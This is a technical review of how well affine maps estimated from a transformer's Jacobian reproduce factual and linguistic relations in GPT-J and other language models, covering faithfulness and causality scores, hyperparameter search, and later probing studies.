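The edited vector replaces s, and the rest of GPT-J then runs. After this edit, GPT-J continued the sentence about Miles Davis with "guitar live with his band". The causality score is the share of such edits after which the first token of the new object is the model's top prediction.

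For GPT-J, dropping 1/β makes each edit 2.25 times as long as the fitted map implies, so the causality score mainly tests the edit's direction. The score doesn't depend on β or on the offset, which cancels, so a map with a poor scale or offset can fail on faithfulness and still produce good edits. This may partly explain why causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, with means of 0.81 and 0.59 respectively.

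An edit might also succeed just by writing the answer into the subject's position for later layers to copy. Hernandez and colleagues checked for this by replacing s with o′ itself, and then with the decoder head's row for "guitar". They also replaced s with s′, which gives the best result an edit of this kind could achieve. On the relations they plotted layer by layer, the results of their edits closely followed those of inserting s′, unlike the results of inserting o′ or the decoder row.

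Even inserting s′ stops working in the later layers. The edit replaces one vector at one layer, but attention in the lower layers can already have passed information about Miles Davis to the rest of the prompt, and the later the edit, the more information has spread. A low causality score at a late layer may therefore be due to the test rather than the map.

### Why the inverse has low rank

The formula for the edit contains W⁻¹, but inverting W directly gives bad edits. The singular values of W are the amounts by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The inverse divides by these values, so where W shrinks a direction almost to zero, W⁻¹ enlarges it greatly.

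Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.01), and let o′ − o be (2, 0.1), where the 0.1 is mostly noise. The full inverse gives an edit of (1, 10), where the 10 is mostly amplified noise. Keeping only the larger singular value gives an edit of (1, 0), which W maps to (2, 0), close to the desired change. The larger edit would do no harm in a linear model, since W shrinks the 10 back to 0.1. But GPT-J is not linear, and a vector that far from any real subject may have unpredictable effects.

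Hernandez and colleagues therefore kept only the ρ largest singular values, where ρ is the rank. If the rank is too low, the edit loses directions that matter. When they varied the rank, the causality score rose until the rank reached about 256 and then declined, while faithfulness stayed stable. Out of 4,096 available directions in GPT-J, they kept between 17, for the gender that a first name suggests, and 243, for antonyms of adjectives. They kept 198 for "plays the instrument".

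### Settings chosen by search

Hernandez and colleagues chose two settings for each relation: the layer from which to take s, and the rank of the inverse. They tried a grid of values and kept the pair with the highest causality score. For GPT-J, the chosen layers were all in the first half of the network, from the initial token vectors to layer 11 of 28, with layer 9 for "plays the instrument". Hernandez and colleagues then chose β to make faithfulness and causality agree as closely as possible across all the relations.

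This last choice affects their finding that relations with high faithfulness also tend to have high causality scores. The correlation was 0.84 with β = 2.25, but only 0.58 with β = 1. When they kept β at 2.25 but chose the layer and rank for faithfulness instead of causality, the correlation was 0.74. The scores are correlated in all three cases, but the 0.84 came after a search for settings that make them agree.

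Choosing β by search does not weaken the claim that some affine map reproduces the model's answers for a relation, because βW is just another matrix and the corrected map is still affine. However, the need for β counts against the stronger claim that the model's computation is itself nearly affine over the whole range of subjects. For example, the straight line through tanh's values at −2 and 2 matches the function exactly at those two points, even though tanh is far from straight between them.

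Overfitting is not much of a concern because a single β was used for all 47 relations. However, Xia and Kalita, who also used GPT-J and scaled only the matrix, found that 7 was the best β for their own relations, which they took from a collection of word analogies. The best value therefore does not depend on GPT-J alone. Valer and colleagues complained that the method is highly sensitive to β and called it "an additional degree of freedom" that makes results inconsistent. A low score could mean either that an affine map fits the relation poorly or that the settings were wrong.

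The risk of inflated scores is greater when β varies too. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues tried all 36 combinations of six layers and six values of β, then reported the best one's score on the same subjects they had used to choose it. They acknowledged that this makes their scores in-sample. Several relations had fewer than ten test subjects, and with so few, the best of 36 combinations can easily score well by chance.

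### What separates this from learning the map

Unlike Paccanaro and Hinton's method, the Jacobian estimator trains neither vectors nor matrices. W is an average of derivatives of the already trained transformer. The correct objects are used only in the demonstrations and to select facts that the model knows, and W is not fitted to them.

When training learns the vectors along with the matrices, it can also move the vectors for people or numbers until some matrix fits the relation, as it did when it placed ten digits on a circle. A map fitted to GPT-J has to use the model's existing vector for Miles Davis, and it has to connect two different layers.

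The original goodness function made the matrices overshoot, whereas derivatives taken at the subjects fall short, and β corrects the shortfall afterwards.

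## Which relations the fitted map reproduces

Hernandez and colleagues ran the first systematic test of fitted affine maps in 2023 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024. They assembled 47 relations and tested three language models: GPT-J, the smaller GPT-2-XL and the larger LLaMA-13B. In GPT-J, mean faithfulness was 0.59, but the maps for individual relations ranged from almost perfect agreement with the model to almost none.

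The relations fall into four groups: factual, commonsense (such as the colour of a fruit), linguistic (such as the past tense of a verb), and bias, which covers stereotypes such as the association of "doctor" with "man". The last two columns below come from averaging and counting the published scores for GPT-J.

| Group | Relations | Facts | Facts GPT-J got right | Mean faithfulness | Relations above 0.60 |
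|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | 0.48 | 7 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | 0.83 | 6 |

Scores are available for 46 relations. One bias relation, the gender that people associate with a university degree, has no score because GPT-J got too few of its facts right. The claim that the method works for about half of the relations is based on the 22 that score above 0.60. That share depends on the cut-off, as 31 relations score above 0.50 but only 12 reach 0.80. It also depends on the mix of relations, since only 7 of the 26 factual ones score above 0.60.

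These scores cover only facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For example, the dataset has 24 capital cities. Eight are used to fit the map, and GPT-J gets the other 16 right, so a faithfulness of 0.88 means that the map matches GPT-J on about 14 of them. For mothers, GPT-J gets only about 183 of 986 right, and the score excludes the rest. Whether the model gets the fitting examples right seems to matter less. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that examples the model got wrong produced equally good maps.

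The next table shows some of the relations that the fitted map reproduces best and worst, together with "plays the instrument". The range of a relation is the set of different objects it can return.

| Relation | Objects in range | Faithfulness | Causality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| past tense of a verb | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| capital city of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
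| plays the instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| headquarters of a company | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| evolution of a Pokémon | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The score for capital cities is more impressive than it looks, because every country in the data has a different capital. For a new country, the map must produce a city that was not among the eight examples used to fit it. There are only six instruments, so eight examples may already include most of the possible answers.

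### Scores that a constant answer could reach

A relation with few objects is easier to get right by chance. The relation between an occupation and the typical age of the people in it has only two objects, so its faithfulness of 0.68 is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Hernandez and colleagues plotted a random-guess baseline for each relation, and the maps consistently scored above it. But random guessing is a weak baseline when one answer is much more common than the others.

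The continent of a landmark is an extreme case. Merullo and colleagues dropped this relation because 74 percent of its answers are Antarctica. GPT-J got about 798 of 939 landmarks right. Even if all its mistakes were on landmarks in Antarctica, Antarctica would still be the answer for about 69 percent of the landmarks it got right. Always answering "Antarctica" would therefore have agreed with GPT-J more often than the fitted map, which scored 0.56.

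The offset alone gave a mean faithfulness of only 0.17 in GPT-J, so constant answers do not explain the results as a whole. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on 28 relations in four newer models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their affine maps had a mean faithfulness between 0.53 and 0.56, while always giving the model's most common answer scored about 0.20. They fitted their maps by regression on three quarters of the facts instead of using the Jacobian, so their scores are not directly comparable with GPT-J's.

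### The same relations in other models

Relations with high faithfulness in GPT-J tended to have high faithfulness in the other two models tested in 2023, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. Hernandez and colleagues ranked the relations by faithfulness in each model and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. GPT-J's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2-XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's. The correlation between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B was only 0.58.

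Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied the method to Mamba, which isn't a transformer. It has no attention and carries information from earlier tokens forward in a running state. Of the maps for the 26 factual relations, 10 had a faithfulness above 0.50 in Mamba, compared with 11 in Pythia, a transformer of the same size, and 13 in the larger GPT-J. Relations with large ranges again did badly in both Mamba and Pythia. The differences between relations therefore don't seem to require attention.

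In 2026, Rohweder and colleagues reran the Jacobian method on OLMo-3-7B with 28 of the relations. Seventeen scored above 0.60, compared with 10 of the same relations in GPT-J. "Plays the instrument" rose from 0.59 to 0.89 and company headquarters from 0.21 to 0.54. Part of this improvement may come from choosing the settings on the test subjects, which favours high scores. Even so, the method still failed on the lowest-scoring relations, whose scores hardly changed. Father and mother scored 0.07 each, and company CEO 0.05.

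### What simpler maps miss

To find out which parts of the affine map matter, Hernandez and colleagues compared it with four alternatives that are simpler or need less computation. The affine map had the highest faithfulness in all four groups of relations.

One alternative applies the decoder head directly to the subject representation, without a map. Its low score rules out the possibility that the answer is already the top token at the subject, which would make a map unnecessary.

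Another baseline uses no matrix and only adds an offset, the average of o − s over eight examples. It also did poorly, so the matrix is needed. But the relation itself could still be just a shift. The subject representation comes from a middle layer and the object representation from the last, and the two layers may encode the same property along different directions, so the matrix may be needed only to translate between them.

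The linear regression used eight pairs of subject and object representations. With so few pairs, regression in its usual form can output only weighted combinations of the eight object vectors, which severely limits it for capitals or comparatives. The Jacobian does not have this limit, because it measures how the model responds to changes in every direction. The comparison therefore favours derivatives when examples are scarce, but it is not a fair test of regression with hundreds of pairs.

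The last alternative applies the Jacobian method to the subject's raw token vector, before the first layer. Its low faithfulness indicates that the map depends on what the early layers add. The raw vector for "Davis" is the same for every person of that name, so it can't encode that a particular Davis plays the trumpet. For the gender of a first name, however, applying the map to the raw vector worked best, with a faithfulness of 0.80. A first name is often a single token, so the early layers may have little to add.

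### Editing the answer

The causality score measures how well the map's inverse can be used to change GPT-J's answer. On the relations plotted by layer, these edits worked about as well as inserting another subject's whole representation, and behaved differently from inserting the answer itself. This supports the claim that the map captures directions GPT-J uses to represent the subject's properties.

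The causality score was higher than faithfulness for 44 of the 46 relations. The exceptions were comparatives and the constellation of a star; the latter had a faithfulness of 0.41 and a causality score of 0.27. The largest gaps included those for the tool for a task (faithfulness 0.29, causality 0.76) and the country of a city (faithfulness 0.44, causality 0.89).

The gap between faithfulness and causality is partly due to errors in offset and scale, which affect only faithfulness, and to settings chosen to maximise causality. Faithfulness also requires the map to produce the answer by itself, whereas after an edit GPT-J's remaining layers still run and may turn a roughly correct subject vector into the right answer. For company CEO, the edits succeeded 31 percent of the time, even though the map almost never named the right person on its own. That is far above chance with 287 possible names,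 so the map did capture something relevant to the answer.

The correlation between the two scores was 0.84 in GPT-J with these settings, 0.85 in GPT-2-XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. The number of objects may account for some of the agreement, because both tests are easier when a relation has only two objects. For example, the two relations that predict an occupation's typical age and gender each have two objects and a perfect causality score.

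Merullo and colleagues generally preferred to measure causality, because faithfulness can be high when a model keeps predicting the same token. The causality test requires an edit to change the answer, so a constant map can't pass it.

### Why late layers do worse

Faithfulness also depends on which layer the subject representation comes from. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the map for "plays the sport of" was good at layers 7 through 17, and faithfulness dropped sharply after that. Other relations showed a similar rise and fall at different layers. No layer gave a good map for company CEO.

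Hernandez and colleagues suggested that a "mode switch" causes the drop. A hidden vector has to carry information about the current word and also help predict the next one. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", late layers at "Messi" may therefore discard information about his sport to make room for predicting the next token, "plays".

They tested this by removing the words that express the relation. The prompt consisted of lines such as "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis", and ended with "Lionel Messi". The next token was now the sport itself, so there was no reason to discard it. Faithfulness kept improving in the late layers instead of falling.

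This result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Without the extra words, "Messi" is the last token of the prompt, so the subject and object representations are at the same position. At the last layer they are the same vector and the correct map is the identity, so faithfulness would have to approach 1 towards that layer whether or not a mode switch exists.

The drop in the original prompt could also occur because attention has already copied Messi's sport to the end of the prompt by layer 17. Changing the vector at "Messi" would then have little effect on the answer, so the Jacobian would be close to zero even if that vector still contained the sport. The experiment cannot show whether the model has erased the information or already used it.

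Hernandez and colleagues chose the layers that were best for edits. Edits stop working at earlier layers than the map does, so the published faithfulness scores for some relations could have been higher at a later layer.

### Whether a large range causes failure

The fitted map failed most clearly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the set of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so the model may use a more complicated process spread over several layers.

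The scores fit this idea at the extremes. All 14 relations with ten or fewer objects have a faithfulness of at least 0.56, and all four with more than 100 objects have 0.21 or less. But small ranges also make agreement by chance more likely, so some of this difference would appear even if the size of the range had no effect on how the model computes the answer.

Among the ten relations with between 44 and 100 possible objects, the number of objects explains little about faithfulness, which runs from 0.15 to 0.98. Comparatives pass easily with 57 objects, while Pokémon evolution fails with 44. Superlatives, with 79 objects, score 0.93, but the country of a landmark, with 91, scores only 0.36. Some relations with fewer objects also score poorly, such as the company that makes a product, which has 30 possible objects and scores 0.31.

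More plausibly, the map does well when the object varies with the subject in a regular way. "Warmer" differs from "warm" much as "colder" differs from "cold", so one map can preserve the word and change its form, however many adjectives there are. No such rule leads from Pikachu to Raichu. Regularity can't be the whole explanation either, because capital cities score 0.88 even though no rule leads from France to Paris. How often the subject and object appear together in the training text also seems to matter.

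Rohweder and colleagues measured the average number of subjects that share an object, which is closely related to range. Its correlation with faithfulness in OLMo was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.064, which is weak evidence of a connection. Several relations in OLMo have almost exactly one subject per object, but their faithfulness scores vary from 0.92 for a country's largest city to 0.05 for a company's CEO.

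The four ranges with more than 100 members contain only names of people and cities, so the data cannot separate the effect of a range's size from the effect of the kind of thing in it. Testing the map on several hundred verbs and their past tenses would help. If the map still worked, that would show that a large range alone is not enough to make it fail.

### What the scores leave out

Both tests check only the first token of the object. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights", which would count as the same answer. GPT-J's map for universities scored 0.64, but it may often have produced only the word "University".

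OLMo's answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people, or 59 percent. The fitted map's faithfulness was also 0.59, so a map that always produced "University" would have scored about the same. The score is therefore no evidence that the map identifies which university a person attended.

The first-token rule makes the failures more convincing because it is easier to satisfy than a full match. Fathers' names also share many first tokens, which makes the test easier still, but GPT-J's map matched the first token only 7 percent of the time.

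Some failures may occur because the model misrepresents the subject. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo associated the star "rho01 Cnc" mainly with machining, presumably because "CNC" also stands for computerised numerical control. If the subject's vector represents the wrong thing, even a good map for constellations is unlikely to produce the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing only facts that the model recalled correctly.

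The dataset also lists only one object for each subject, although many fruits come in more than one colour. This doesn't invalidate faithfulness, which only requires the map to match the model's top answer. But a correct answer that the dataset doesn't list counts as a mistake by the model, and the fact is excluded from the test. The scores don't show whether the map would rank a second correct answer highly.

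The 47 relations are a small sample, and some overlap. Capital city and largest city often have the same answer, and several of the bias relations concern gender. The sample includes no numerical or physical relations, and none that require logical inference or a chain of several facts. Some test sets are also very small. GPT-J gave the correct election year for only nine or ten of the presidents in the test, and the faithfulness of 0.52 had a standard deviation of 0.20 across the 24 trials.

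The wording of the prompt made little difference for the four relations Hernandez and colleagues checked. They tried two to four wordings for each, and mean faithfulness varied by at most 0.05 within a relation. But Valer and colleagues, who trained a probe instead of using the Jacobian, found that linearity varied with the wording, the model and the layer. A low score from the Jacobian estimator means that this method produced no good map with the settings tried, and researchers have since found more linearity with other estimators.

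## Whether a failed fit means a non-linear relation

High faithfulness from the Jacobian estimator proves that a suitable affine map exists, but when faithfulness is low, some other W and b might still fit. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect test questions in a model's training data, similarly notes that a negative probe result is weak evidence of absence, because it covers only what a linear readout can find at one chosen place in the network.

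For every relation that Hernandez and colleagues tested, even the one between a person and their father, there is probably an affine map that takes all the subjects to the right answers. GPT-J's hidden vectors have about four times as many coordinates as the largest relation has subjects, so such a map exists unless some subjects' vectors are exact combinations of others. That map may still be useless for subjects outside the set. Whether a map estimated from some subjects works for others depends partly on the relation, but also on the number of examples, the target of the map and the method of estimation.

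### A matrix without an offset

Xia and Kalita kept the Jacobian estimator but separated the map into its matrix and offset, and took their relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has forty relations with fifty word pairs each. Some relations inflect a word, such as the plural of a noun, and some form a new word, such as "teacher" from "teach". Others concern word meaning or general knowledge, such as the colour of a thing. As in the 2023 work, they built each map from eight examples and tested it on other pairs that the model completed correctly. In GPT-J, they tried subject representations from layers 3 to 9 and reported the best result for each relation, averaged over four runs.

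They compared the full map βWs + b with the matrix alone, Ws.

| Relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and offset |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| All other relations | 40% | 61% |

The matrix-only version needs no β because, apart from the effect of any bias in the decoder head, multiplying Ws by a positive number does not change the ranking of the tokens. The 90 percent figure therefore does not depend on β, whereas other results with this estimator do, which makes them hard to compare.

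Xia and Kalita also tried the offset alone, s + b. It could not reproduce morphology, but it did well on many of the relations for which the matrix alone did badly. One likely reason is that b, the average of o − Ws over the examples, moves every output towards the typical answers, such as colour words. That helps little with plurals, because almost every noun has a different plural and the map has to preserve the noun's identity.

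The pattern was similar in Llama-7b, whose layers run attention and the multilayer perceptron in sequence, whereas GPT-J runs them in parallel. With Llama-7b, Xia and Kalita also tested plurals and colours in eight other languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build words from long chains of endings. On plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56 percent and the affine map 68 percent. On colours, the matrix alone scored 19 percent, the offset alone 45 percent and the affine map 70 percent. A researcher who allowed only matrices would have called the colour relation non-linear. The 12-point gap on plurals is also wider than the 5-point gap on English morphology, so there is less reason to drop the offset outside English.

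The 90 percent score counts first tokens, which are easy to get right for some of these relations. The answers for adjectives with "over-" begin with only four different tokens, so a map that mostly returned "over" would score well. For some other relations, the map often returned the stem instead of the full word. For nouns in "-ness", Xia and Kalita counted 7 correct forms, 35 stems and 6 errors, while for plurals they counted 42 correct forms and no stems or errors. They did not test whether the maps could edit the model's answers, and relied on the correlation that Hernandez and colleagues had found between faithfulness and causality.

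### Training the map on known answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, dropped the Jacobian and trained an affine probe for each relation. The input is the subject's hidden vector s, and the target is d, the row of the decoder head for the first token of the correct answer. Training minimises

1 − cos(Ws + b, d),

where the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss ignores length. When Ravfogel and colleagues tried squared error instead, the lengths of the outputs collapsed, a relative of the problem that Paccanaro and Hinton had met in 2000.

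Ravfogel and colleagues wrote W as a product of two thinner matrices, which limits its rank to 512. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden vectors have 4,096 coordinates, this still leaves about 4.2 million weights, and the largest set of people had 866 members. A probe of that size could memorise its training data, so they trained it on 80 percent of the subjects and tested it on the other 20 percent.

The data covered 42 relations in five categories, and the models were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-4. For each test subject, Ravfogel and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well its row matched the probe's output. The mean reciprocal rank is the average, over the test subjects, of 1 divided by the rank of the right token. If the right token comes first, second and fourth for three subjects, the mean is (1 + ½ + ¼)/3 = 0.58. The table shows the published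 scores averaged over the five models.

| Category | Relations | Mean reciprocal rank before the first layer | Mean reciprocal rank at the best layer | Right token first at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

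These scores are far above chance, which is about 1 in 100,000, and above the score from always giving the most common answer. But part of the signal is present before the first layer, when the vectors contain only the tokens of the name. A surname alone is a good clue to a person's language or country, so a probe can often get these right even if the person never appeared in the model's training data.

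Ravfogel and colleagues called their target "strictly more demanding" than the 2023 target. The earlier map approximated the last-layer hidden vector, which may differ between two trumpeters even though the model gives the same answer for both. Their map has to send every trumpeter in the direction of one fixed row, the row for "trumpet". Success therefore suggests that the subject's vector already contains the answer's direction in a form that a single affine map can extract.

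Both tests measure whether the right token ranks first, so the scoring is not stricter in the same way. The new probe was also trained on hundreds of subjects instead of eight, and it did not have to reproduce the parts of the last-layer vector that don't affect the answer. But it had to find the correct answer whether or not the model had learned it, so missing facts may explain some of the low score for films.

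Claude had supplied the original facts, so Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the probes on T-REx, a dataset compiled without a language model that aligns Wikipedia text with a database of facts. They kept only facts for which the right first token was among the model's top three predictions. Across three models, the probes ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 percent of test cases, while always guessing the most common answer was right in 14 to 18 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy was 86 percent for languages spoken, 57 percent for citizenship and 35 percent for place of birth.

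On T-REx, the probes did best at about 75 percent of the model's depth. For the main data, Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50 to 80 percent, but in their full results it ranges from a quarter of the way up to the last layer, which is best in 11 of the 25 combinations of model and category. The scores level off in the upper layers, so the exact position of the peak means little.

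That plateau bears on why faithfulness drops in late layers. In these five models, probes can still read the subject's attributes in late layers, with at most a slight decline at the top. They should fail there if models discarded the attributes, as Hernandez and colleagues suggested. The result fits the other explanation better, that attention has already copied the information to the end of the prompt. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and relations.

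### Matching the whole distribution

Valer and colleagues began with definitions, which they took from theoretical work by Marconato and others. Let f(s) be the model's hidden vector at the end of a text s, and f(s, q) the vector when a question q follows the text. In the most general definition, the model represents q linearly within a subspace if some matrix L and vector d satisfy

P f(s, q) = P(L f(s) + d) for every text s,

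where P projects onto the subspace. Asking the question then has the same effect there as applying one affine map to the vector for the text alone.

The definition they tested concerns a short list of possible answers, such as "past", "present" and "future". Each answer y gets a weight vector w_y and a bias b_y, and the model passes if

P(y | s, q) = exp(w_y·f(s) + b_y) / Σ_y′ exp(w_y′·f(s) + b_y′)

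for every text and every answer on the list. A weaker version requires only the same top answer. Suppose the model gives the three tenses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probe gives 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The probe passes the weak test, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is 0.19 instead of zero.

Their probe learns the weights and biases by minimising this divergence from the model's own probabilities. It needs only a collection of texts and a question, not the correct answers, so in principle it can pass even when the model is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B was slightly worse at telling facts from opinions than a baseline that always chose the more common class, but the probe could largely predict the model's answers.

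Valer and colleagues used four collections of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences, each for a different question: what language a sentence is in, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They trained on 80 percent of each collection. The table gives the results for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when the probe always picks the model's top answer. The last two columns are for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained only on the model's top answers.

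| Question | Possible answers | Agreement, shuffled data | Agreement, probe | Divergence, probe | Agreement, classifier | Divergence, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Truth | 2 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The classifier nearly matches the probe on top answers but does much worse on probabilities. Faithfulness measures only agreement on the top answer, so it doesn't show how well a map reproduces the rest of the model's output.

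In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the probe again agreed with the model on tense and truth, with scores of 0.90 or more, but the divergences were larger, at 0.23 and 0.42. Agreement fell to 0.62 for language and 0.50 for fact or opinion. The last of these questions was a poor test in any case, because Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence. A constant output satisfies the definition trivially, with all the weights at zero. To detect such cases, Valer and colleagues calculated

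1 − H(average distribution) + average H(distribution),

where H is the entropy, scaled so that an even split gives 1. A model that always answers 50–50 scores 1, while a model that is certain of one answer for half the sentences and certain of the other for the rest scores 0. Gemma scored 0.91 on fact or opinion.

Valer and colleagues ran the Jacobian estimator on the same questions. It performed about as well as their probe only on truth, where it did slightly worse in Llama and slightly better in Gemma, and it failed on the other three. They concluded that the estimator misses linear structure that their probe detects.

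The comparison supports this, but it favoured the probe, which had thousands of training sentences while the Jacobian estimator had five. The estimator also needed a different prompt, which sometimes changed the models' behaviour. Gemma, for instance, leaned heavily towards "Arabic" and "Swahili" when naming languages. Valer and colleagues also tried values of β only up to 5, and 5 was the best value for three of the four questions in Llama and for language in Gemma, so a larger value might have worked better. Xia and Kalita had settled on 7. The estimator did well only on truth, where the best values for both models lay inside the range.

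### Probes that learn what the model does not use

Training a map on many examples makes a failure more informative, but it also makes success easier, because the probe may compute something that the model does not. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this. A control task keeps the same inputs but gives them random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 0.97 and 0.90 on the two tasks and another scores 0.96 and 0.70, their selectivities are 0.07 and 0.26, so the second probe's success is better evidence about the vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones, which is one reason to prefer them even when the question is not about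 linearity.

The score on a control task depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity does not fully isolate the probe's effect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes running a control task on a model with random weights, where accuracy dropped substantially.

For relations, a control task could assign each musician a random instrument. No probe could then predict the instruments of new musicians better than chance, so splitting the data by subject, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, already rules out success by memorising subjects. Valer and colleagues used the same kind of control, a shuffled baseline that pairs each sentence's vector with the answers for another sentence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports similar controls for small models trained on formal tasks. On one task with two equally common answers, control probes scored between 0.498 and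 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

Testing a probe on held-out subjects and random labels can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Suppose a model's vectors store the instrument twice, as (1, 1) for trumpeters and (−1, −1) for guitarists, and the model uses only the second coordinate. A probe that uses only the first identifies every musician's instrument correctly, including new musicians', and fails on random labels, as it should. But changing a trumpeter's first coordinate from 1 to −1 leaves the model's answer at "trumpet", so the Jacobian would give that coordinate no weight.

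Only an intervention, such as the edits behind the causality score, can reveal this difference. Ravfogel and colleagues made similar edits in small transformers they had trained on artificial facts. The edits changed the answer for the chosen relation and mostly preserved the answers for other relations. They acknowledge that their evidence for the pretrained models is only correlational. Neither Valer and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested their maps by intervention, and Lu and colleagues note that a causal claim would require it.

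Interventions can also give misleading negatives. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its title, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". If the model reads both copies of the instrument, deleting one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses that copy.

### What each test counts as a failure

| Test | Basis of the map | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
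| Faithfulness (Hernandez and colleagues) | derivatives at eight subjects | the map's top token differs from the model's |
| Causality score (Hernandez and colleagues) | inverse of the same map | the edit does not make the new object the top token |
| Matrix alone (Xia and Kalita) | derivatives at eight subjects | the top token differs when the map has no offset |
| Trained probe (Ravfogel and colleagues) | up to about a thousand subjects with correct answers | the correct token does not rank first, or ranks low |
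| Divergence probe (Valer and colleagues) | thousands of the model's own distributions | the probabilities differ, even if the top answer is the same |

The two tests can give opposite results for the same fact. If the model wrongly predicts that a trumpeter plays the guitar, a map that also returns "guitar" passes on faithfulness but fails the test of Ravfogel and colleagues. A map that returns "trumpet" fails on faithfulness but passes their test. A report of a low score should therefore state what the map was supposed to match.

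The newer studies also provide little evidence about the relations on which the Jacobian estimator failed most clearly. Valer and colleagues tested properties of sentences, with at most 20 possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues included some relations whose answers are people's names, such as the founder of a company and the director of a film, but their averages by category do not show the results for these relations. Their final set of relations did not include a person's father or mother.

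Lu and colleagues come closer, because they fitted affine maps by regression to the relations of Hernandez and colleagues. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much closer in direction the map brings the subject's vector to the object's:

average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)].

The scores they list include 0.94 for the country of a landmark, 0.92 for both the constellation of a star and the maker of a product, 0.69 for fathers and 0.62 for company CEOs. The first three relations had faithfulness scores of only 0.31 to 0.41 in GPT-J, so those low faithfulness scores may be partly due to the estimator. Fathers and CEOs remain at the bottom under both methods. However, the cosine is a lenient measure, because if the vectors for countries all point in similar directions, a map that always returned their average would also score well.

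Repeating the Jacobian method on newer models cannot settle whether the method is at fault. Rohweder and colleagues ran it on OLMo-3-7B and six other models, including Qwen3.8 27B. In all seven, a second readout, estimated without using the relation, partly predicted which relations would have high faithfulness, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.74. The differences between relations are therefore probably not just noise. But the second readout also uses averaged Jacobians, so both could fail in the same way.

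For fathers and CEOs, a linear map could fail because the subject representation contains the name in a non-linear form, or because the name is not there and the model retrieves it later. A non-linear probe, trained on the same subjects and tested on new ones, could help distinguish these cases. If it succeeded where the affine probe failed, the information would be present in a form that no single affine map had captured. *Refit the Probe* describes a similar comparison on its formal tasks. For one property, the non-linear probe scored 0.53 and the linear one 0.56, so the restriction to a linear map did not cause the low score. Xia and Kalita, Ravfogel and colleagues, and Valer and colleagues fitted only linear or affine maps to pretrained models, which leaves both explanations open.

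## Whether the fitted maps encode relations or broader properties

A map can fit a relation well and still encode something more general. For example, a map that takes the Eiffel Tower to France may encode the relation between a landmark and its country, or it may pick out the country associated with any subject. In the second case, it should also take Camembert to France. Testing the map only on landmarks cannot distinguish these possibilities.

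### The size of the maps

In GPT-J, the matrix for one relation has about 16.8 million entries, and 47 such matrices have about 789 million. The low-rank inverses that Hernandez and colleagues used for edits take far fewer numbers to specify, with ranks from 17 to 243 and an average of about 122. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r pieces, each of which maps the subject vector's component along one direction to one direction in the output. Specifying all r pieces takes about 8,192r numbers, so even rank 243 needs about 2 million, about an eighth of the full matrix.

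This and the levelling-off of faithfulness at higher ranks suggest that most directions in each matrix have little effect on the answer.

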